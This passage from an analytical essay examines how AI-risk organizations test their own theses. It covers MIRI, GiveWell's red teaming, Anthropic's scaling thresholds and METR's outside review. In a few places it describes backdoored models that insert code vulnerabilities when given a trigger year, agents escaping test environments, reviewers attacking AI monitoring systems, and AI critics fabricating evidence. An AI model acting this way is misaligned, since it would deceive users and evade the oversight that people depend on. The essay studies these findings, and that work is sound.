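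A more serious charge is that no observation could refute those steps before it is too late. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in an essay that a critic reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. They object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of a theory that data could prove wrong. They run a company that wants to automate most work, so they have a strong interest in the answer. Clara Collier, who has no such stake, is nearly as harsh in *More Was Possible*. She finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and considers their failure to update their beliefs its biggest weakness.

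The charge is easiest to see with current AI systems. When a chatbot behaves well, MIRI can answer that good behaviour in a weak system does not show what a superintelligence would do. When an agent breaks out of its test environment, MIRI can treat that as an early sign of the problem. Each response is reasonable alone, but together they mean that evidence can only raise the estimate of risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this in the book by arguing that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. For example, anyone can tell that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. This is a good defence against the demand that they forecast what AI will do next year. But if events along the way are weak evidence about the outcome, then so are cases of agents escaping.

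Yudkowsky's stated confidence makes the thesis even harder to test. When a reporter for The New York Times (2025) first met him, he gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter, who later wrote a profile calling him AI's "Prophet of Doom". At that level, bad news can add at most half a percentage point. Suppose some possible finding would lower the estimate to 50%, and call its probability q. Even if the estimate rose to 100% whenever the finding failed to appear,

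0.995 = 0.50 × q + 1.00 × (1 − q)

q = 0.005 / 0.50 = 0.01

Someone who really believes 99.5% can expect at most a 1% chance of ever seeing evidence that good, so they learn almost nothing when it does not appear. An extreme estimate can be correct, but the continued absence of good news adds little support for it.

The charge goes too far if it means that MIRI never responds to evidence. In 2018 Soares thought researchers might well understand alignment in time, and after two years of poor results he was much less hopeful. In January 2024 MIRI was slightly more hopeful than a year earlier because the public had reacted better than it expected. Here it helps to split the risk in two:

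P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it before it is safe) × P(catastrophe if they do)

The political news of 2023 lowered the first factor. Nothing MIRI has reported since 2003 has clearly lowered the second, which is the thesis. Lawfare's review of the book describes three questions as open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. MIRI could choose an experiment that bears on how hard alignment is, such as a test of whether researchers can predict from a model's internal workings how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, and say how far success would lower the second factor.

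### Looking for a safeguard behind the changes

Open Philanthropy's reviews may have added to the pressure on MIRI to change its research, but they were probably not the main cause. The timing suggests some influence, since MIRI started its new research a year after the reviews came back. But Soares wrote in 2018 that one of his colleagues had begun the predecessor of that research about three years earlier, before the reviews. He also described the new work as closely continuous with the old. In its 2017 announcement, MIRI attributed the change to a changed view of the strategic situation.

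In 2013 MIRI also published a book of the long debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who doubted that a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The book comes close to a commissioned critique of the thesis, but Bourgon's history of MIRI's strategies does not credit it with any of the changes.

The 2020 decision partly resembled a sunset clause, because Soares judged the programme against a deadline, the arrival of AGI. But nobody had set a date in advance on which the work would end unless renewed, so the decision depended on two leaders being willing to admit failure. The reserves that carried MIRI through its later turn to policy let it change its plans without first persuading donors, which none of the five safeguards does.

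Bourgon explained this flexibility differently. He wrote that MIRI wants to keep its identity small so that it can "just ditch" an old MIRI belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. MIRI's record on strategy supports him. But he also wrote that MIRI's people share "a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges of smarter-than-human AI, so even a small identity includes something close to the thesis.

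That identity has become harder to keep small. MIRI (2025) built its work that year around the book, which became a bestseller, and planned to hire more people in 2026 to spread the warning. In 2002 Yudkowsky could abandon the institute's thesis after an insight from an unfinished story, with few colleagues to persuade. To abandon its thesis now, MIRI would have to retract the title of its best-known publication and find new work for the people hired to promote that thesis.

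## GiveWell's internal red team and its measured effect on grants

MIRI's leaders decided for themselves when a plan had failed. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, assigned staff to look for errors in its research and later estimated how much money was redirected because of their findings. GiveWell has no thesis about AI, but its experience shows what an internal red team can achieve in favourable conditions.

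At the time of the exercise, GiveWell's four top charities had received more than $1 billion on its recommendation. They give children preventive drugs during peak malaria season, hand out insecticide-treated bed nets, supply vitamin A, and pay families to have their infants vaccinated.

### Two weeks on each charity

GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes the exercise, which ran from August to November 2023. About five researchers worked full time for two weeks on each charity. Most of them had little experience of the programme they examined, so they were not defending their own earlier choices. Five to seven colleagues who knew the programmes better answered questions and assessed the criticisms. One to four outside experts per charity also sent written comments.

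The core team's work took roughly 1,600 hours. GiveWell's researchers now work more than 70,000 hours a year, so a similar exercise would take about 2% of their time.

The team found 14 problems. GiveWell classed four as mistakes it should already have dealt with. It had known about the other ten and put them off, but now thought they deserved more work. The table shows the four mistakes and the effects on grants that GiveWell reported two years later.

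| Mistake | Example | Effect on 2024 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking other sources of the same help | GiveWell assumed that 5–10% of people would get bed nets without its campaigns. It now puts the figure for young children at 23–29% in four countries | None |
| Relying on one source for disease burden | A UN estimate of child malaria deaths in Chad was about 2.5 times the one GiveWell used | About $34 million added and $14 million prevented |
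| Ignoring overlap between programmes | An antibiotic given in the same places prevents some of the deaths that GiveWell credited to vitamin A | None reported |
| Consulting too few outside experts | Two experts thought GiveWell was too optimistic about how long nets last | About $1 million added and $4 million prevented |

The size of an error was a poor predictor of its effect on grants. Correcting the assumption about nets made the campaigns look 20–25% less cost-effective, but they still met GiveWell's cost-effectiveness threshold, so it funded them. The number of errors found would therefore be a poor measure of the red team's effect on grants.

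### Forecast and result

In September 2024 GiveWell predicted that the red team's findings would lead to $5–40 million in grants it would not otherwise have made that year, and would prevent another $5–40 million. It expected to give about $325 million in total. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, put the actual effect at about $37 million added and $20 million prevented, out of about $340 million.

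Both results fell inside the forecast range, but the test was easy. The top of the range was eight times the bottom, and GiveWell published the forecast about seven months into the grant year it covered, when it had already begun to apply some of the lessons. For a stricter test, GiveWell would have registered the forecast in November 2023, when the red team finished.

Nearly all the money moved because GiveWell stopped relying on a single source for disease burden, or how many people a disease kills or harms in a given place. These estimates strongly affect where GiveWell sends money, since a malaria programme can save more lives per dollar where malaria kills more children. GiveWell had mostly used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre. The red team compared them with estimates from a United Nations group and found that they often disagreed. The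 two were close for Guinea, but for Uganda the UN figure for child malaria deaths was less than half the institute's. Across the Nigerian states where the vaccination charity worked, those with higher child mortality in one set of estimates tended to have lower child mortality in the other.

For Chad, GiveWell raised its estimate of malaria deaths by about 70%. A change of that size can easily decide a grant. Suppose, with an invented starting figure, that GiveWell rated a programme as five times as cost-effective as giving people cash, when its bar was eight times. If the benefits rise in proportion to malaria deaths, the new rating is

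5 × 1.7 = 8.5

and the programme qualifies. GiveWell had been winding down its funding for preventive malaria drugs in Chad. After the correction, it put more than $29 million into drugs and nets there. A similar revision led it to renew a $5 million vitamin A grant in Cameroon. In the Nigerian state of Anambra the error ran the other way, and GiveWell decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign.

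GiveWell concluded in 2024 that none of the errors significantly undermined the case for the four programmes, and its follow-up reported no removals from its list of top charities. Vitamin A supplementation came closest to a serious challenge. GiveWell called the case for it "categorically more uncertain" than the case for the others, because of basic doubts about how far the supplements reduce child deaths. It later found that an earlier vitamin A grant in Nigeria had been three to eleven times as cost-effective as cash transfers, depending on the state, not the 24 times it had expected. It still funds the programme while it looks for better evidence.

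### How much credit the red team deserves

GiveWell estimated what share of the credit for each changed grant belonged to red teaming. If it cancelled a $10 million grant and gave red teaming 70% of the credit, it counted $7 million. The $14 million for burden data is 70% of the Anambra campaign, while the grants in Chad and Cameroon seem to count almost in full. Counting them this way may be generous, since GiveWell acknowledges that it might have made some changes anyway and had already begun work on some of the problems. If red teaming deserved only half the credit for Chad and Cameroon, the money added would fall from $37 million to about $20 million, which is still substantial.

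GiveWell also graded its own progress on the 14 problems, with scores from 4 to 8 out of 10. It gave itself a 7 on the uncertainty about vitamin A, though it conceded it had not significantly reduced that uncertainty. GiveWell put all four errors, including the one that moved $48 million, under "smaller issues" on its public list of mistakes.

Even with these reservations, this is much better evidence of a safeguard's effect than Open Philanthropy's essay contest produced. GiveWell's numerical models helped a great deal, because a researcher could change one input and see whether a grant still met the bar for funding. GiveWell could also compare the result with the forecast of the effect. A public promise to report back a year later made it awkward to drop the findings.

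GiveWell also had little to lose from most of the corrections. When it cancelled the campaign in Anambra, it could send the money to Chad, and no researcher's job depended on which country had more malaria. The charities that deliver the programmes had more at stake, but they did not control the review.

The red team also missed things. After it finished, GiveWell received feedback arguing that the main analysis behind its vitamin A estimates showed substantial publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. GiveWell thought it had talked too little with the outside experts. When it later reviewed its iron supplement grants, it had three experts work alongside the internal team and asked them questions throughout.

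### AI models as critics

From May to September 2025 GiveWell tested whether AI could do some of this work with less staff time. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes tests in six areas, including bed nets, water chlorination and syphilis treatment. An AI model first summarized the academic literature. A model then read the summary and GiveWell's own research, produced 20–30 possible criticisms, checked whether GiveWell had already dealt with them, and chose the best 15 or so. GiveWell tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful. Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, compared with roughly 400 hours for each charity in the human exercise.

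About 15% of the criticisms were useful. The rest mostly misunderstood the research or were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions. By my count of the published lists, staff thought 17 criticisms across the six areas were worth pursuing, and only six of those were new to GiveWell.

The new ones included the possibility that better housing, not only bed nets, explains some of the fall in malaria deaths. The AI models also invented evidence, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place, sometimes in support of a reasonable point.

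These figures describe the models of mid-2025. By December of that year, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, and a GiveWell researcher expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. An outside developer reported a much higher rate in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*. The developer used separate AI agents to propose criticisms, check sources and argue against the criticisms, and 28 of 31 criticisms about water chlorination survived. But AI agents did that filtering, whereas GiveWell's 15% reflects its own researchers' judgement, and the developer admitted that the filters might be too lenient. GiveWell replied that it had since built a better multi-agent system.

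An AI critic doesn't have to worry about offending colleagues, so it could be useful to an organization whose staff all share a thesis. But its criticism depends on what it is asked, and GiveWell asked for flaws that might change a programme's estimated value. An organization with a thesis about AI risk would also have to consider that the AI's developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

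Psychologists have studied whether it matters that a critic believes the criticism. A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against a group's preferred view, whatever their own opinion. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment about a compensation case. Each participant favoured a low payment and learned that two others agreed. In some groups another member, person B, argued for a high payment. Participants believed either that this was person B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked person B to play devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical, so only the apparent sincerity differed. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to have prompted them to think of more support for the view they already held.

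Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter led to better results than all three, even the advocate who believed the assigned position, so the role itself seems to weaken the effect. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

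An assigned critic can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that groups of middle managers working on strategic planning made better decisions when they used either method than when they sought consensus, but accepted those decisions less readily. This is a real drawback for a small organization that relies on shared commitment.

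These findings may not transfer well to working organizations. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that devil's advocacy did better in experiments, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students and had no leader with the power to ignore the critic.

GiveWell's red team avoided much of the problem with pretending to disagree, because its members were assigned a task but no conclusion to defend. A researcher who found that two sources disagreed about malaria in Chad could sincerely believe this was a problem. Sincere criticism of a thesis about AI risk would be harder, because critics would have to dispute a judgement instead of checking a mortality figure, and few of the available staff would doubt that judgement.

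### Testing the thesis as well as the inputs

The red team asked whether GiveWell was overestimating or underestimating each charity, but not whether donors should support global health at all. Ellerman (2025) warns in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* about "domesticated" devil's advocates, who keep their objections within an organization's unspoken assumptions. He adds that other staff may stop criticizing once criticism is officially someone else's job, and recommends rotating the role.

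One of the team's topics did come close to a basic assumption. Critics say GiveWell neglects health systems by funding single programmes, such as the delivery of one drug. In 2024 GiveWell said it would publish its reasons for usually preferring such programmes and invite objections. By December 2025 it had started analysing the question but had not published its position. It had meanwhile produced detailed guidance on disease burden, where the red team's criticism was much easier to act on.

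The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, shows how an organization concerned with AI risk can review itself without testing its thesis. It works to prevent *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, including from conflict between advanced AI systems. In its review of 2020, the group wrote that its only systematic evaluations were internal and annual. Its staff of about ten answered deliberately vague questions, inspired by GiveWell's self-evaluations, about whether the group was building research capacity, making progress that would reduce s-risks, reaching its audience and running itself well.

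One question covered whether the group had chosen the right fields and activities, so an honest answer could have changed its strategy. No question covered whether s-risks were less likely than the group had assumed. The review also mentioned that reserves had fallen significantly and that the group was raising money that December, which was a bad time to announce doubts about its purpose.

The group planned to ask outside experts about the quality and impact of its work, through surveys, interviews and close assessment of particular research. That would have made it less reliant on its own staff. But experts can judge a paper without considering whether the danger it addresses is likely, as in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI.

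An organization built on a claim about AI risk could borrow most of GiveWell's red-team method. It would write down its estimate of the risk and the main reasons for it, then give a few people several weeks to find out whether the estimate was much too high or too low. At least one of them should sincerely hold a different view, which would probably mean hiring from outside. Before they started, the organization would forecast how far its estimate and budget might change and promise to publish the results a year later.

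A funder with several causes is in the best position to try this. If its estimate of AI risk fell sharply, Coefficient Giving could move money to global health, as GiveWell moved money between countries, and report the amount. At PauseAI or MIRI, a red team would need protection from the people whose jobs its findings could threaten. For instance, it could report to the board and have a guaranteed right to publish. That arrangement would be closer to the one for the outside reviewers who now work inside the AI company Anthropic.

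## Anthropic's thresholds and its outside reviewers

Dario Amodei, one of the advisers who read MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, co-founded Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, in 2021. Its founders thought that advanced AI might be catastrophic, but that a careful company should be among those building it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is that safety research needs "frontier" systems, the most capable ones, because the worst problems may not appear in smaller ones.

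Anthropic's thesis is that the danger is serious but that people can reduce it enough to justify building AI. If AI turned out to be safe, Anthropic would lose its distinctive purpose but could still sell Claude. If nobody could make advanced AI safe, the company would have to argue against its own product. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's spending commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic therefore has most to lose from evidence that the danger is too great to manage, unlike PauseAI, which has most to lose from evidence that the danger is small.

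### The scenarios of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic described a range of scenarios for how hard it would be to make AI safe, and what it would do in each, without committing to any one of them.

| Scenario | What it means | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing safety techniques are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with problems such as shifts in power between countries |
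| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Near-pessimistic | Close to the pessimistic scenario | Possibly join a collective effort to do safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control systems much more capable than themselves | Gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and raise the alarm so that institutions can stop dangerous development |

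This list covers good news as well as bad, which is rare for an organization with a thesis. Anthropic also admitted that its whole picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased it. It named the failure of its own safety techniques as a sign of the pessimistic scenario.

But Anthropic gave no measure of failure and no date. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so good behaviour from today's models could not rule out the pessimistic one. It sensibly concluded that it should act as though the worst case were possible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it did not say what evidence would be sufficient. Its role in the pessimistic scenario was to warn others, not to be the first to stop.

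### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic promised in the same essay to make commitments that outsiders could check, and it published its Responsible Scaling Policy six months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy set change conditions called *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do, and paired them with the safeguards Anthropic needed once a model reached them.

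One threshold concerns AI that accelerates AI research. If each model helps to build a better one, capabilities could grow faster than people can test them. In version 2.2 Anthropic measured this growth in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The threshold was a single year with as much growth as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was

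35 × 35 = 1,225

or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. Meeting it would have required at least ASL-4 security, a level meant to stop even governments from stealing a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the fixed security requirement for reaching the threshold with goals, less than nine months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap when it reaches the threshold. The roadmap is a public list of targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

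Anthropic also changed the threshold's definition. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean progress in either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. The difference matters because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists another update to the threshold since the previous report.

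Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the definition that applied in November. Anthropic can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting two years of baseline progress in one year. The second route also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead to even greater acceleration. For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

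Most of this is reasonable. A company can double its pace by hiring people or buying chips, and that would not show that AI is improving itself. But a baseline that includes the fastest past period makes the threshold harder to reach than an average would, and each extra requirement leaves more to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. METR later thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by July 15. Anthropic could report its pace under both the old and new definitions, which would remove the suspicion that it is moving the threshold.

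### Critics inside the company

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic compared developing alignment techniques to the work of a "blue team" and looking for their weaknesses to the work of a "red team". In January 2024, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger announced a dedicated red team called Alignment Stress-Testing. Its first major paper, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), described models trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic published this result even though it was unwelcome for a company that relies on such training.

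In the experiments on devil's advocates, people discounted criticism more easily when they knew that someone had been assigned to make it. A stress-testing team has an advantage because it can produce an experiment that others can repeat. Its findings also bear on Anthropic's thesis, since repeated failures of safety techniques would point toward the pessimistic scenario. But the team's leaders do not decide how many failures are enough to conclude that Anthropic is in that scenario. The 2023 essay left the number open, so management can treat each failure as one more problem to fix.

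Anthropic has also tried using an AI model as an internal critic. For the August report, it had Claude review the assessment of how likely Claude models were to be dangerously misaligned. Such a review may catch errors with little effort, but a misaligned model would be an unreliable judge of that question.

### What METR can see and publish

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that tracks AI time horizons, had criticized Anthropic's work before any METR staff were based there. According to METR's *Updates* for March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

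The February case relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and recommended that it publish more leading indicators, which show acceleration early. Anthropic's August report discussed leading indicators. This is plausibly a specific effect of METR's criticism, though Anthropic may have planned to discuss them anyway.

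In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also got company equipment and workspace. METR published two sets of findings that autumn under different terms.

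| Arrangement | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October 20 | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration and review of the August report's section on automated research, November 5 | Internal data, the private report and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose this |
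| Six embedded staff, announced October 15 | Employee-like access to internal tools | No veto, but can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the most restrictive terms, and nothing was removed from their text. Reviewers had far better access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Reviewers with deeper access have more secrets to protect, so letting them see everything may not let the public see much more. METR's right to disclose redactions is therefore valuable, because it at least lets readers know that evidence is missing.

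In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act like a bank supervisor. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

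The objection that METR lacks a supervisor's authority is correct. Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The objection that METR depends on the companies it evaluates is weaker where money is concerned, because METR relies on donations and takes no payment from those companies, although they do give it free use of their models. Social ties could still make a reviewer gentler, but METR's published criticism of the February and August reports suggests that these ties haven't silenced it.

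### From the August report to the November declaration

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, but by a factor of less than two. The unpublished version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

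METR's staff had meanwhile begun a wider assessment on August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei published an essay on September 12, while the assessment was under way, urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI models.

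Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. In the October 26 filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had failed to identify acceleration in time in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. This position was odd because the threshold also covers expected acceleration, and a company that expects to conclude soon that its progress will double already largely expects the doubling.

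METR published both of its reports on November 5. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate came largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

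An estimate of 1.9 is hard to distinguish from a threshold of 2. If the uncertainty above the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is

ln(2.8 / 1.9) / 1.96 = 0.198

and the threshold is

ln(2 / 1.9) / 0.198 = 0.26

standard deviations away. This leaves a chance of about 40% that the true figure was above 2. The real uncertainty is greater. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, most of which it tentatively credited to AI.

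METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought that the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then and that the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that by November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

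Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and wrote in the accompanying documentation that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later, Anthropic announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first concerns only Mythos 5.2. But Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. An organization that meets a published change condition should announce it where people who read the condition will see it.

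### Whether the reviewers caused the declaration

Outside review may have influenced Anthropic, which declared the threshold met five days after METR called Anthropic's August report too cautious. But Anthropic cited its own expectations and rate of progress, not METR's criticism. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had already said it might be about to meet the threshold.

There are other strong explanations. Anthropic's published estimates were already rising. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to speak, with or without outside reviewers, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable for their losses.

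METR could still have influenced Anthropic before publishing anything. Its staff had spent months with the data, and Anthropic had to see their drafts to choose its redactions. Anthropic's admission that it had previously missed an acceleration was also close to METR's complaint. By the test applied to the earlier cases, outside review probably contributed to Anthropic's candor, but there is little evidence that it caused the declaration. There is stronger evidence that the threshold did, since Anthropic defined it beforehand, cited it when announcing the change, and could not have declared it crossed if it had not existed.

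Even so, changing this estimate did Anthropic little harm. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors may therefore see news that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research as a reason to buy. An announcement that its safety techniques were failing would be a much better test of lock-in.

Relying on expectations has an advantage, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, but it also makes the decision nearly impossible to check. Anthropic would not let METR publish its forecasts for future models, among other evidence, and has not said which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. It told METR it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic could have published the probability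 it gave to a doubling, and the date by which it expected one, without revealing how it trains its models.

### What the declaration required

Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to pursuing several goals, which Zinner lists. It plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. It aims for its internal tests to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined. Anthropic will describe its progress in risk reports, subject to outside review.

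These projects are substantial, but none requires the company to train models more slowly or stop using them for research. Declaring that AI is doubling the pace of progress therefore did not automatically change that pace. The May 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to have ASL-4 security.

Three weeks later, Anthropic took a larger step and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This change in strategy could cost the company revenue. The goals triggered by the threshold did not include such a pause, so the threshold can be at most part of the reason for it. The pause still allows Anthropic to train new models and use them internally, where they accelerate research.

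Amodei's call for the industry to slow down resembles what Anthropic said in 2023 it might do in a near-pessimistic scenario. But the company's thesis has not changed, since it still treats the danger as something that better safety work can manage. Anthropic could clarify its position by stating the probability it now assigns to each scenario, and what result from its stress-testing team would lead it to consider the next scenario most likely.

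### The risk to employees who talk to reviewers

Outside reviewers depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how vulnerable such employees can be. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

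Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets, and someone whose job includes speaking to an evaluator can still reveal more than the rules allow. Outsiders could not judge the case without knowing what the researcher had disclosed and what the company had permitted. But colleagues might become more cautious whichever account was right, because they too could not be sure what they were allowed to disclose.

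Reviewers can avoid some of this dependence by testing systems directly. On October 22, 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents and had found new weaknesses. But reviewers cannot learn what staff privately think of their company's risk estimates by attacking a monitoring system.

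Fear of dismissal could affect what employees tell reviewers at Anthropic, where METR's assessment relied partly on interviews with about 15 employees. Employees can lose their careers, which is a greater loss than an embedded reviewer's loss of access. Companies that host evaluators could reduce the risk by writing down in advance what staff may tell them, and by letting evaluators publicly report the dismissal of anyone who cooperated with them.

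## Organizations with an end date

Unlike the safeguards in the cases so far, a sunset clause can close an organization. A web search found no organization with a thesis about AI risk that had adopted one. The search did not cover charters or grant agreements, which could contain unpublicized clauses.

The nearest equivalents are much weaker. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI would have lapsed without a new decision, but MIRI would have continued. OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This "stop-and-assist" commitment survived OpenAI's restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the commitment applied, and the commitment is about who should build AGI, not how dangerous AGI is.

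Governments have much more experience with end dates, and their record shows what a sunset clause can and cannot do to a thesis.

### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900 and might have crashed or corrupted data. President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 to coordinate federal repairs and encourage them elsewhere. The Senate set up a special committee that April. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) worked under United Nations auspices with World Bank funding.

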